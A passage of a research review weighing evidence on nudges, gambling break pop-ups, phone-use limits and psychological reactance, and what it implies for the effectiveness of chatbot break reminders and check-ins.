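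They still defended averaging, comparing it to how people read restaurant ratings. Most people would trust 4.7 stars from 200 diners over 5 stars from two, because they suspect the 5-star rating is partly luck and mentally move it towards the average restaurant's. Maier's group adjusted the result of the bedtime-text trial in the same way. They combined its d of 1.18 with the corrected average for reminders and similar aids and got 0.07, so the trial's own result had a weight of only 5 or 6% in the final estimate.

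The 0.07 estimate depends on the other reminders in the collection being a fair guide to bedtime texts, and the bloggers would say they are not. But 1.18 comes from a subgroup of 20 teenagers in a trial that found no effect overall, so 0.07 is surely the safer forecast. The trial doesn't give a company good reason to expect a bedtime feature to work.

### Why some nudges can work when the average is near zero

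Many nudges can work even when the average effect is near zero, if others move behaviour in the wrong direction. After correcting for publication bias, Maier's group estimated that true effects have an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.32, and that 21.5% of them exceed 0.3. Their method assumes that effects follow a bell curve, which would also put about 14% of nudges below −0.3, a substantial effect in the wrong direction.

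Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, give an even wider range and illustrate it with a sleeping pill. A pill with effects like those of nudges would add eight minutes of sleep a night on average, but it might add as many as 108 minutes or take away 92, and patients couldn't know beforehand which to expect. If this range is accurate, an untested check-in has a considerable chance of backfiring.

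However, the negative effects in these calculations are mostly inferred. In September 2026, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack re-examined the Mertens data in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* and pointed out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. A bell curve centred near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones, so the models imply that the missing negative effects went unpublished. He argues that the data fit another explanation equally well, in which most nudges have a tiny positive effect, a few have a large one, and hardly any backfire.

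He therefore analysed the positive results alone, without assuming a bell curve. Their average after correction was d = 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. He estimated that 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repetition, and that about 6% are false positives in the statistical sense, though the interval for that figure extends to 25%. Barely significant results are less trustworthy. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025), a statistics paper that uses the same data, estimates that around 32% of them are false discoveries.

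Schimmack's 0.37 is the average effect of nudges that work as intended. A designer can't know beforehand whether a new check-in will work, so 0.37 is too optimistic as a forecast. The abrupt stop in the estimates at zero also counts against his alternative. If most nudges had tiny positive effects, many small studies would produce estimates below zero by chance, and journals that published everything would include them. Some failures are therefore very probably missing from the collection, but a result that falls below zero by chance isn't evidence of real harm, so the collection can't show how often nudges truly backfire.

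### Two later reviews

*Assessing nudge impact* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect was d = 0.27, according to the summary in *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026). Averaging over several models of publication bias gave an estimate of 0.29, but correcting for small-study effects gave 0.004. Hu and colleagues cautioned that such corrections can go too far. They also rated most of the meta-analyses as low in quality, and only three had been preregistered, meaning that the researchers had publicly fixed their plan in advance.

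Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, a reanalysis of 144 estimates of how far information, appeals, social comparison and similar measures reduce environmentally harmful behaviour. The average reduction was 0.093 before correction for publication bias and zero after it, with strong evidence for no average effect. But that result came almost entirely from one model of small-study effects. When Hardaker and colleagues left such models out, the average reduction was 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive.

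Before any correction, the average reduction in their data was 0.335 in studies with fewer than 100 people per condition, 0.137 in those with 100 to 500, and 0.028 in those with more than 500. Publication bias would produce this decline, but so would using stronger interventions on smaller groups. Statistical correction alone can't separate the two explanations, so a complete set of trials, including the failures, is better evidence.

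### The records of two nudge units

For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the results of every trial run from 2015 to July 2019 by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. Most of the trials had never appeared in a paper. DellaVigna and Linos kept 126 randomized trials, with over 23 million people, that had a clear control group, a yes-or-no outcome and no financial incentive. They compared these with 26 published trials that met the same conditions.

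In the published trials, a nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points, from an average of 26.0% without it. In the nudge units' trials, it raised that share by 1.4 points, from 17.2%. Published papers whose best result was just statistically significant outnumbered those whose best result narrowly missed significance by more than four to one. The units' records showed no such imbalance. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without any significant result had about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. Adjusting for this, they put the average effect in the published trials at 3.2 points, though with a standard error of 1.9.

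Differences between the two groups of nudges may also explain part of the gap, alongside publication bias. Academics more often approached people in person or changed how a choice was laid out, while the units relied more on letters and emails. These differences could account for two thirds of the gap if trial size is ignored. The two explanations overlap, because trials of in-person nudges also tend to be small.

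Some of the published effects were unreliable. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a Data Colada blog post, traced the three largest to one study in a Swedish supermarket. In one case, a person dressed as an employee told shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than others, and the organic share of sales rose from 25% to 76%. The study compared sales with the previous week's instead of randomly assigning shoppers. Without that paper, the academic average is 6.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos rechecked the 37 largest effects, dropped the faulty ones and also got 6.4, which is still more than four times the nudge units' figure.

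For a message that a company sends to everyone, 1.4 points is the better guide. The figure includes the failures, and it comes from trials so large that luck had little influence on the average. The units also delivered their nudges much as an assistant delivers a pop-up, in writing, to large numbers of people, with nobody present to persuade them. The figure can be converted to an approximate effect size by multiplying the difference in log odds by √3/π:

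d ≈ 0.55 × [ln(0.186 / 0.814) − ln(0.172 / 0.828)] ≈ 0.05.

That is very close to the 0.04 that Maier and colleagues found after correcting a different collection of studies for publication bias. The agreement makes a small positive average more believable than either 0.43 or exactly zero.

Suppose 1,000 people see a break reminder and 172 of them would have stopped within ten minutes anyway. If the reminder had the nudge units' average effect, 186 would stop. A company with millions of users could influence many people at almost no cost. But for each additional person who stops, about 70 others see the message with no net change in what they do, so even slightly annoying each of them could outweigh the benefit.

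The effect of a break reminder could well be smaller. The units mostly asked for a single action, such as re-enrolling in a savings plan or repairing a house to meet city regulations. A break reminder asks people to stop something they are enjoying, perhaps every evening. In Hu and colleagues' synthesis, the effect on health behaviour was 0.17, and its interval included zero. Conti and colleagues suggest that this is because diet, exercise and taking medicine have to be kept up day after day, although the differences between subject areas were not statistically reliable. The trials also measured only whether people acted. Any effect on loneliness or dependence would probably be smaller still.

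The 1.4 points is an average over every version the units tried, but an organisation can keep only the best one. A company that tests several wordings of a reminder might therefore do better than average, provided it measures whether people stop and not just whether they like the message.

Expert predictions are a poor substitute for such a test. DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the nudge units' average effect, and the median forecast was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the actual figure. People who ran nudges professionally came much closer, with a median of 1.95. The others were probably more familiar with published studies than with the results of large government trials.

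### Defaults and reminders

Nudges also differ in whether the person has to notice them. A default is the option that applies if someone does nothing, as when an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out, so it works even on people who never read the form. A reminder or a piece of information can only work if someone reads it, accepts it and acts on it. Results for one type are therefore a poor guide to results for the other.

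Mertens and colleagues divided nudges into three types. "Structure" covers defaults and other changes to how options are arranged, "information" covers facts and feedback, and "assistance" covers reminders and commitment devices. The table gives the averages that Maier and colleagues calculated for each, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Type | Uncorrected d | Corrected d, all results | Corrected d, most precise result per study |
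|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

The data strongly favour an average effect of zero over any other value for information nudges, moderately favour it for assistance nudges, and are inconclusive for structure nudges. The narrow intervals describe only the averages. Individual reminders may still work, since Maier and colleagues found evidence that effects vary within all three types.

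Other reviews rank the types in the same order. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* grouped interventions by the mental process they act on, and found an average effect of 0.52 for those that change the effort an action takes, against 0.20 for those that work through attention or through memory. These figures are not corrected for publication bias, so they are all probably too high. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a review of 78 nudges meant to reduce meat consumption in food service. Changing the default, which 12 of them did, was the only type that worked. Hardaker and colleagues' corrected estimate was practically zero for information and 0.169 for the measures they classed as nudges, but there were only 11 such nudges and the evidence for an effect was inconclusive. Hu and colleagues found 0.40 for structure and 0.23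 for information, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

*How well do nudges work*, a summary of the Mertens results, suggests the usual explanation, which is that a change in structure demands less thought. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the repeated ranking makes it seem, partly because the reviews draw on some of the same studies. "Structure" also includes things few people would call a nudge, such as the bigger pasta portions. Defaults can also fail. In one meta-analysis cited in Szaszi and colleagues' 2025 review, 17% of default studies found no effect and 3.5% found a negative one. In a study of colonoscopies, attendance was 22% lower when patients received an appointment by post than when they had to arrange one themselves.

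Check-ins are a kind of reminder or information, whether they suggest a break or state that the chatbot is not human. The nudge units' trials mostly used these kinds of message and excluded changes to defaults, so their 1.4-point effect applies to check-ins better than any average that includes defaults. Even reminders produce conflicting results, and *Scaling Nudges* (2025) gives two reminder studies as an example.

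To get the advantage of a default, a company would have to change what happens when the user does nothing. For example, a companion app could end each session after an hour unless the user chose to extend it. Switching on Claude's optional break reminder for everyone would change who sees the message, but each person would still have to read it and decide to stop.

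## Prompts to pause in gambling, social media and phone use

Online casinos, social media platforms and phone apps interrupt people with suggestions to stop, and researchers have counted how many people do stop. These prompts resemble a chatbot's break reminder more than the nudge units' letters do, because they arrive while people are doing something they enjoy.

### Pop-up messages on gambling sites

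In 2011 a German-language online casino began using a pop-up to tell players when they had played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour, and to ask whether they wanted to continue. Of the few thousand players who got that far, nearly all kept playing, but 45 stopped at exactly 1,000 games, compared with five before the casino introduced the message.

In September 2013, the casino replaced the text with a longer one written by Auer and Griffiths. It told players that "only a few people play more than 1,000 slot games", that playing longer does not improve the chance of winning, and that a break often helps. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared 800,000 sessions from the three months before the change with 800,000 from the three months after. With the old text, 75 of 11,232 long sessions ended at the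 pop-up (0.67%), compared with 169 of 11,878 with the new text (1.4%).

Auer and Griffiths convert this doubling to an effect size of d = 0.42, eight times the 0.05 calculated above for the nudge units' trials. But the new text ended only about eight more sessions in every 1,000, while the nudge units' messages changed the behavior of 14 in every 1,000 people. The conversion uses the odds ratio, which can be large even when hardly anyone stops in the first place. When responses are rare, the number of extra people who stop is a better guide than d.

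The casino did not randomly assign the new text, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the difference. The pop-ups themselves almost certainly caused the stops, because sessions ended unusually often at exactly 1,000 games but not at 990 or 1,010. It is unknown whether the people who stopped at a pop-up gambled less that week. Most of them (83% with the old text and 71% with the new) ignored the pop-up at least once in another session.

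Laboratory studies look much more encouraging. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, pooled 18 papers and found an average effect on behaviour of about 0.51, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.75, on a scale nearly identical to d. The outcomes included the amount bet, the speed of play and whether players kept to a spending limit. Fourteen of the papers reported only laboratory work, and just two followed participants up, one for a week and the other for two. Results varied widely between studies.

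The average was about the same in real gambling settings as in laboratories, but this is less reassuring because the real-world group includes both casino comparisons, where the ratio is large but the number of people is tiny. Four of the laboratory studies also tested pop-ups about a spending limit that players had set for themselves, rather than a general warning. Players who got these reminders were more likely to keep to their limits, but a reminder of someone's own decision may well have more influence than a message a casino writes for everybody.

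Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, invited French online gamblers to a hospital laboratory to play on their usual site with their own money. They randomly assigned each participant to get four pop-ups containing warnings about risk, questions such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?", or nothing. Among the 58 people in the analysis, neither the warnings nor the questions clearly changed how much they bet or how long they played that day.

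The control group in this trial saw blank pop-ups, so the trial tested the effect of the questions in the pop-ups, not the effect of being interrupted. With 16 to 23 people in each group, it could have detected only a large effect. Two weeks later, sports and horse-race bettors who had seen the questions had spent less time gambling than those who had seen blank pop-ups, but they had not bet significantly less money. The researchers made many comparisons, so the difference in time may be due to chance.

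About 54% of participants who saw messages said that the pop-ups disturbed them, and among people at risk of a gambling problem it was 69%. Several compared them to advertisements. Most participants, including 65% of the at-risk group, still thought such messages could protect players, although 83% said that the pop-ups had little or no effect on their own gambling.

Britain's gambling industry adopted the slogan "Take time to think" in 2021. Newall and colleagues (2023) tested it in a randomized online roulette experiment and found no convincing evidence that it reduced how much people bet. The slogan gives players no information about their own gambling and does not make it easier to stop.

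### Forced breaks

A forced break goes further than a check-in because the player can't dismiss it. It is meant to end the trance-like absorption, or dissociation, that some gamblers experience in long sessions, and to give them time to reconsider. But one experiment suggests it can also make people want to gamble more.

In *Breaks in Play*, Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2015) had 141 university students play simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each student to no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break, and the breaks came with no message. Students given a three-minute break reported more craving to gamble than those given none, and those given eight minutes reported the most. Dissociation did not differ between the groups.

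One explanation is habit. A gambler bets, sees the result and bets again until the sequence becomes automatic. Interrupting it then causes unpleasant tension, which the gambler feels as an urge to play because playing would relieve it. A longer break prolongs that tension. The phone game Candy Crush uses forced waits commercially. Players who run out of lives must wait several minutes or pay to continue, and one news article partly credited these waits for the game's profits. Reactance could add to the urge, since the gambler did not choose the break.

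The students had no money at stake, though, and 15 minutes is a short session. People also don't always act on a craving. *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour* (Parke, Dickinson and colleagues) found that three-minute breaks made people bet more slowly during a run of losses, especially if the break included a task that required self-restraint, but had no overall effect on how long people kept gambling. If craving did affect real gambling, players should return sooner after a longer break or bet more when they return.

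The first field study tested a mandatory break on Norwegian video lottery terminals (a type of gambling machine), which locked for 90 seconds after an hour of play. *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) matched these interrupted sessions with similar ones that players had ended just short of the hour. Interrupted players spent more over the next 24 hours, but they would probably have done so without the break. Everyone in the comparison group had decided to stop, while many of the interrupted players presumably wanted to continue.

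A later experiment avoided this problem. For *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (2021), Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues worked with Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling operator, and randomly assigned 21,129 online players to different breaks after an hour of continuous play. About 60% kept the site's existing 90-second break. The others got breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes, with a button for logging out. The table shows the results for the groups that saw no information about their wins and losses.

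| Break | Median wait before playing again, after the break ended | Longest-waiting quarter waited at least | Median change in amount bet, hour after against hour before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, no logout button | 0.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes | −20.4% |
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | −19.2% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes | −19.1% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes | −17.3% |

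Players did not return sooner or bet reliably more after longer breaks. The drop of about a fifth in every group probably has little to do with the breaks, because the breaks interrupted unusually intense sessions and a calmer hour tends to follow an intense one anyway. These results are evidence against the idea that craving makes gamblers play harder after a break. They don't rule it out, because every group had a break of some length and nobody asked the players how they felt.

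They do not work very well for breaks either. After half of the 15-minute breaks, the player was gambling again within seven minutes. The logout button lengthened the wait by about 24%, which is only seven seconds on a wait of half a minute. Telling players how much they had won or lost that day made no reliable difference to when they returned. But *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review, describes two trials in which students who got a one-off comparison of their gambling with that of other students later reported gambling less. Perhaps people take in such information better when they are not in the middle of a session, though the students may also have under-reported their gambling.

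*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023), a second analysis of the experiment, examined whether longer breaks helped the players who usually hurried back. The 15-minute break increased their waiting time by 1,863%, compared with 966% for the more patient half, but the gain in minutes was smaller. They had typically waited about ten seconds before the experiment, so their increase amounts to roughly three minutes, compared with more than 13 minutes for the patient players, who had typically waited 84 seconds.

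Most of the effect disappeared when the site restored the 90-second break. Only players who had had more than nine 15-minute breaks still waited significantly longer than before, by 60 to 66%. About 97% of players in every group remained active on the site, so the longer breaks did not drive them away. Norsk Tipping also caps monthly losses, and its heaviest players usually reach the cap early in the month, so a break may postpone their spending without reducing it.

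A much longer break had a much larger effect on the same day. In August 2021 a company that runs British online casinos began locking players out for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a day. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after it, using data on 2,021 players. The share who deposited again that day fell from 73% to 32%. Players were not randomly assigned, but a drop this large and sudden is hard to attribute to anything other than the break.

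The next day, the share who gambled was slightly higher than before the change (71% against 66%). Money left in the account is a likelier explanation than craving, because the share who deposited more money that day hardly changed (59% against 58%). A player who made a tenth deposit and gave up during the lockout still had that deposit to spend. Auer and Griffiths found no difference in how much such players deposited, bet or played a few weeks later. The break stopped many people for an evening, and some of the gambling probably moved to the following day.

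### Prompts on social media

TikTok's tests suggest that a prompt can have almost no effect on total use. In 2023 the company announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could enter a passcode to carry on. In the tests, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to internal documents from a Kentucky lawsuit against TikTok that NPR reported on in 2024. One document listed improving public trust through media coverage as a measure of the tool's success.

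In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) had better results with a pop-up modelled on those of TikTok and Instagram. For a week, an app on 104 people's phones detected when they had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes. It then chose at random between a pop-up that suggested a break, dark spots that slowly covered the screen, and vibrations that grew stronger. The spots and vibrations took three and a half minutes to reach full strength. The researchers hoped this gradual increase would interrupt people less abruptly than a pop-up while becoming harder to ignore.

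People stopped fastest after the plain pop-up, with a median time of 7 seconds, compared with 28 seconds after the vibrations began and 56 seconds after the first spots appeared. People with low self-control responded faster to the pop-up than to the vibrations, whereas people with high self-control responded about equally fast to both. A clear message may therefore work better than a subtle one for the people who have most trouble stopping. The pop-up also got the highest average rating, although people who ignored it for about a minute rated it lower than those who stopped at once.

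Seven seconds is too fast for the wording of the pop-up to explain. Participants had a small financial reason to stop, because a questionnaire appeared when they stopped scrolling after a prompt, and they earned 50 pence for each one they completed. Every participant got a prompt each time, so the study cannot show how many would have stopped anyway. After about one in eight pop-ups, the person began another long scrolling session within five minutes, and the app did not record shorter sessions.

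Twitter tested a prompt that asked users to reconsider a reply before posting it if its software judged the reply likely to be offensive. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomized experiment in which users who got these prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. They cancelled about 9% of the tweets that triggered a prompt and revised about 22%, so more than two thirds went out unchanged. They also wrote fewer offensive tweets afterwards.

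This effect is modest, but it is on the harm itself and not only on time spent. It is also more relevant to check-ins about decisions than to break reminders. An assistant that has just drafted a furious resignation letter could ask whether the user wants to wait until morning to send it. That user would have a specific decision to reconsider, while someone three hours into a conversation may have none.

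### Delays and self-set limits on phones

The phone app one sec intervenes earlier, when a user tries to open an app they have selected in advance, such as Instagram. It makes them wait a few seconds, shows a message meant to make them reflect, and offers a button to cancel. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) analysed six weeks of data from 280 users. The users abandoned 36% of their attempts to open the selected apps, and made 37% fewer attempts in the last week than in the first. But they had installed one sec because they wanted to use their phones less, and the study had no control group, so some of the decline may be due to their own resolve.

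Grüning and colleagues then tested the components separately in an online experiment with 500 people. The option to cancel had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but the message did not. The cancel button makes leaving as easy as continuing, whereas someone who taps an icon normally ends up in the app unless they take a further step to close it.

Here again, people who set limits for themselves may already be more determined to cut back. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) dealt with this by randomly choosing which of about 2,000 American Android users could set daily limits on their apps. Access to this optional feature reduced the use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by an average of about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. That average includes people who never set a limit, so the difference is due to the feature and not to the kind of person who chooses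 to use it.

The 22 minutes are about 15 times TikTok's minute and a half. This may be partly because people are more likely to obey limits they choose than limits a company imposes, but the two tools also differed in strictness. Some of the limits in the experiment were difficult or impossible to override on the day, whereas a teenager on TikTok only had to type a passcode. The experiment's participants were also adults who had joined a study of phone use. A fair test would let some people choose their limits and impose identical limits on others.

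People who choose a limit also tend to abandon it. The iPhone app Detox briefly blocks selected apps after a period of continuous use that the user sets. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (Peña--Albert, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) found that 252 of the app's 472 daily users had switched this feature off or set the period so long that it never took effect. The researchers randomly chose 138 of the 252 to see a prompt that suggested switching it back on, with a block after ten minutes of use, and 63 of them (46%) accepted.

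Among those who accepted, the share whose use triggered a block on a given day rose from 30% to 59%, while in the control group it fell from 39% to 31%. The researchers put the gain at 36 percentage points, but this compares willing people with everyone in the control group, willing or not. Using all 138 people who saw the prompt keeps the comparison random:

average change after a prompt = (63 × 28.8 − 75 × 9.0) / 138 ≈ +8.3 points

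difference from the control group = 8.3 − (−7.5) ≈ 16 points.

Even this smaller gain disappeared after about a month. The gain was also in the number of people the app interrupted, not in how much time they spent on their phones, and a person has to scroll for ten minutes to trigger the block. Among those who turned down the prompt, the decline was not significantly steeper than in the control group, so there was no clear sign that asking had put them off. Claude's optional break reminders could have the same problem with dropout, since users can switch them off when their resolve fades. Occasionally asking users whether they want to switch the reminders back on might bring some of them back for a few weeks.

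### How far the results apply to chatbots

The components that helped most gave people a simple way to stop when they were about to act or could not continue anyway. The cancel button in one sec did this, as did Norsk Tipping's logout button on a much smaller scale. Asking people to reflect had little effect by itself, whether through one sec's message, the British slogan or the questions in the French trial. OpenAI's break reminder looks weak by comparison, because neither of its two buttons ends the session. Adding a button that does would be inexpensive and easy to test.

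Strictness also matters, as the 60-minute lockout shows, but stricter measures burden people who had no problem. A gambler loses little by being unable to bet for an hour, but a chatbot user might be preparing for an exam or asking about a child's fever, so a company has much less room to make its prompts stricter. Judging by the casino's results, an imposed reminder that is easy to dismiss might immediately end about one long chatbot session in a hundred. The figure could be several times higher or lower, because gambling and chatbot use differ in ways that could affect it either way.

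People move from one slot game or short video to the next with hardly a decision in between. A pop-up can make them notice what they are doing, which may be why some stop. Someone who types a paragraph to a chatbot is already paying attention, so they may learn nothing new from the same pop-up. But many conversations, unlike slot games, reach a natural end, where a reminder would interrupt nothing.

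If the habit explanation of craving is right, whether a reminder backfires could also depend on when it interrupts the user. Stopping a lonely user halfway through an account of a breakup might leave a stronger urge to return than stopping them after the chatbot has replied, though no one has tested this. The gambling experiments are also a poor guide to the users who cause most concern, since the students in the craving study were not selected for gambling problems and the French trial excluded problem gamblers on ethical grounds. The Norwegian experiment did include heavy players, but it recorded their bets and not their distress. Gamblers who stay away also keep their money, and lonely companion users have no obvious equivalent benefit.

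## Reactance: when advice feels like a threat to freedom

Most of the gamblers and phone users who ignored a prompt seem to have carried on much as they would have without it, but reactance could make people carry on for longer. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966, and *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* traces it through social psychology, clinical psychology and the study of persuasion.

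### Brehm's theory

*When Visual Communication Backfires* describes the theory in four parts, each leading to the next. First, a person believes they are free to do something, such as chat for as long as they like. Second, something threatens that freedom, and an attempt at persuasion is enough. Third, the threat produces reactance, an unpleasant state that drives the person to get the freedom back. Fourth, they try to restore it.

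The most direct way to restore a freedom is to exercise it, which after a break reminder means continuing to chat. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* lists other ways: arguing against the restriction, thinking less of whoever imposed it, and aggression. A user can therefore feel strong reactance to a reminder, decide that the company is intrusive, and still log off.

Brehm expected people to show more reactance when the threatened freedom matters more to them. If he was right, a break reminder would provoke less reactance in someone formatting a spreadsheet than in someone whose nightly conversation with an AI companion is the best part of the day. The dependent users for whom companies write these reminders would then resent them most.

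A classic example comes from Dade County, Florida, which banned products containing phosphates in 1972. According to *Counterfinality*, people smuggled phosphate detergent in from neighbouring counties or bought it in vast quantities. Residents of Miami, where the ban applied, also rated phosphate detergent as better at cleaning clothes than residents of Tampa did. But people who liked the detergent had good reason to stock up whether or not they felt reactance. The ban also removed the option entirely, whereas a break reminder leaves the user free to continue.

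### How researchers measure reactance

The usual questionnaire for measuring reactance comes from Dillard and Shen, who proposed in 2005 that reactance consists of anger and counter-arguing. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* reprints the items. Four measure the perceived threat, for instance "The message tried to make a decision for me". Another four measure whether the message made the person feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry. To measure counter-arguing, Dillard and Shen had people list the thoughts the message prompted. Researchers with large samples often use ratings of how negative those thoughts were instead, as in *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media*.

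The anger and the counter-arguments tend to arise together, so researchers call this account of reactance the intertwined model. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants, Rains tested it against rival models and found support for it.

*The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* describes experiments in which poor arguments and personal insults also provoked intertwined anger and negative thoughts. A high reactance score therefore shows that people disliked a message, but not that they disliked it because it threatened their freedom. When Claude checks in on a user it suspects is losing touch with reality, the user may be angry because the suspicion is insulting, and adding "but it's your choice" wouldn't address that.

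### Anger, weaker persuasion and backfire

A forceful message can make people angry, persuade them less than a gentler one would, or make them do more of what it discourages. Only the last of these effects is a backfire, and it has by far the weakest evidence, though people often treat the three findings as one.

There is good evidence that forceful language makes people angrier than milder language does. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) pooled 33 studies and found that forceful language increased both anger (r = 0.21, or about d = 0.43) and negative thoughts (r = 0.17, or about d = 0.35). The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. A university's campaign for mask-wearing provoked resistance among students (Dillard, Tian and colleagues, *Persuasive messages, social norms, and reactance*).

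The link from anger to weaker persuasion is consistent but modest. In Li and Shi's data, angrier people were less persuaded (r = −0.23). Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants, and Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that they too found a relatively weak link between reactance and persuasion. If anger were the only route from forceful wording to weaker persuasion, the effect would be roughly

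0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05,

or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even this may be too high, because the second correlation does not come from random assignment. Someone who already disagrees with a message is likely to be both annoyed by it and unpersuaded.

A message can be less persuasive than another and still work. Suppose 10 in 100 users stop within ten minutes without any reminder, 14 stop after a polite one and 12 after a rude one. The rude reminder is less persuasive than the polite one, but it still helps. It would backfire only if fewer than 10 stopped. A study that compares only two wordings can't detect a backfire, because it has no group without a message.

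*Ditch the directives*, a Hong Kong Baptist University press release about Li and Shi's work, says that forceful language drives audiences to do "the exact opposite" of what they're asked. The correlations don't support that, because they compare forceful wording with mild wording, and angry people with calm ones.

Krpan and Dolan (2021) made the necessary comparison in *You Must Stay at Home!*. In autumn 2020, 1,969 people in Britain each chose a COVID-19 recommendation that they could follow better, such as washing their hands more often. The researchers randomly assigned them to get no further message, a request that stressed they were not obliged to comply, or a command that they "absolutely must" comply under every circumstance. Three days later, they reported what they had done.

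The command clearly provoked reactance. On a seven-point scale, perceived threat to autonomy averaged 4.5 after the command and 2.9 in each of the other groups, and anger at the message was about a point higher after the command. But the command was still more persuasive than no message, though less persuasive than the request. On a scale from 0 to 10, intention to comply averaged 5.2 with no message, 5.7 after the command and 6.4 after the request.

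Krpan and Dolan's statistical model suggests that the command itself raised intentions by about 1.5 points, while the perceived threat lowered them by 0.5 and anger at the message by 0.4, for a net gain of about 0.6. This split is approximate because the researchers measured threat and anger instead of assigning them at random. But it illustrates how a message can provoke reactance and still have a positive effect overall.

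The differences in behaviour were smaller. On a scale from 0 to 4, average compliance was 1.87 with no message, 1.83 after the command and 2.04 after the request, and no difference was reliable after correction for the number of tests. The command is unlikely to have lowered compliance by more than about 0.2 points, which is reasonable evidence against a large backfire from a single message. It is weaker evidence about a reminder that returns every evening, and people may have accepted orders in a pandemic that they would resent from a chatbot.

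### Direct, polite and hesitant chatbots

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested reactance to advice from a chatbot. The study asked 158 Americans to imagine they were about to go against a recommendation, for example by ordering fast food despite high blood pressure. Each person told a chatbot about the plan and received one or two sentences of advice against it, generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They did this twice, once for a decision that affected themselves (about diet, sleep or money) and once for one that affected society (about travel, water use or voting).

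The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbot styles. The direct chatbot told people what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one made suggestions, such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal". The third used "verbal leakage": it seemed to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself, as in "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle." Participants rated the messages from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how the advice affected their plan.

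| Measure | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing no change of intention | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers describing an intention to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Politeness therefore did best on both reactance and intentions. Even the direct chatbot caused little anger on average, scoring 2.45, well below the midpoint of the scale. But some people reacted much more strongly. One participant wrote, "I don't want a technological parent", and said the advice to go to bed "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", but added that the algorithm was right.

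The study could not have measured whether the advice backfired, though these comments sound as if it did. It had no comparison group that received no advice. The researchers also sorted the answers into no change, some reconsideration and an intention to change, with no category for people who now wanted the burger more. They put a participant who wanted to go ahead "out of spite" under no change, along with people who didn't care.

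A drawback of politeness is that several participants found the polite chatbot bland or generic, and one expected to "just forget about it". Some participants found verbal leakage funny and human, and liked it for calling them out. But the evidence that it was more engaging is limited to surprise and favourable comments. The three styles scored about the same when Cox and colleagues asked whether the message had grabbed people's attention or made them stop and think. Verbal leakage also caused more guilt than politeness. One participant felt so ashamed after the advice about food that they would "probably not eat", which would be a serious side effect in someone with an eating disorder.

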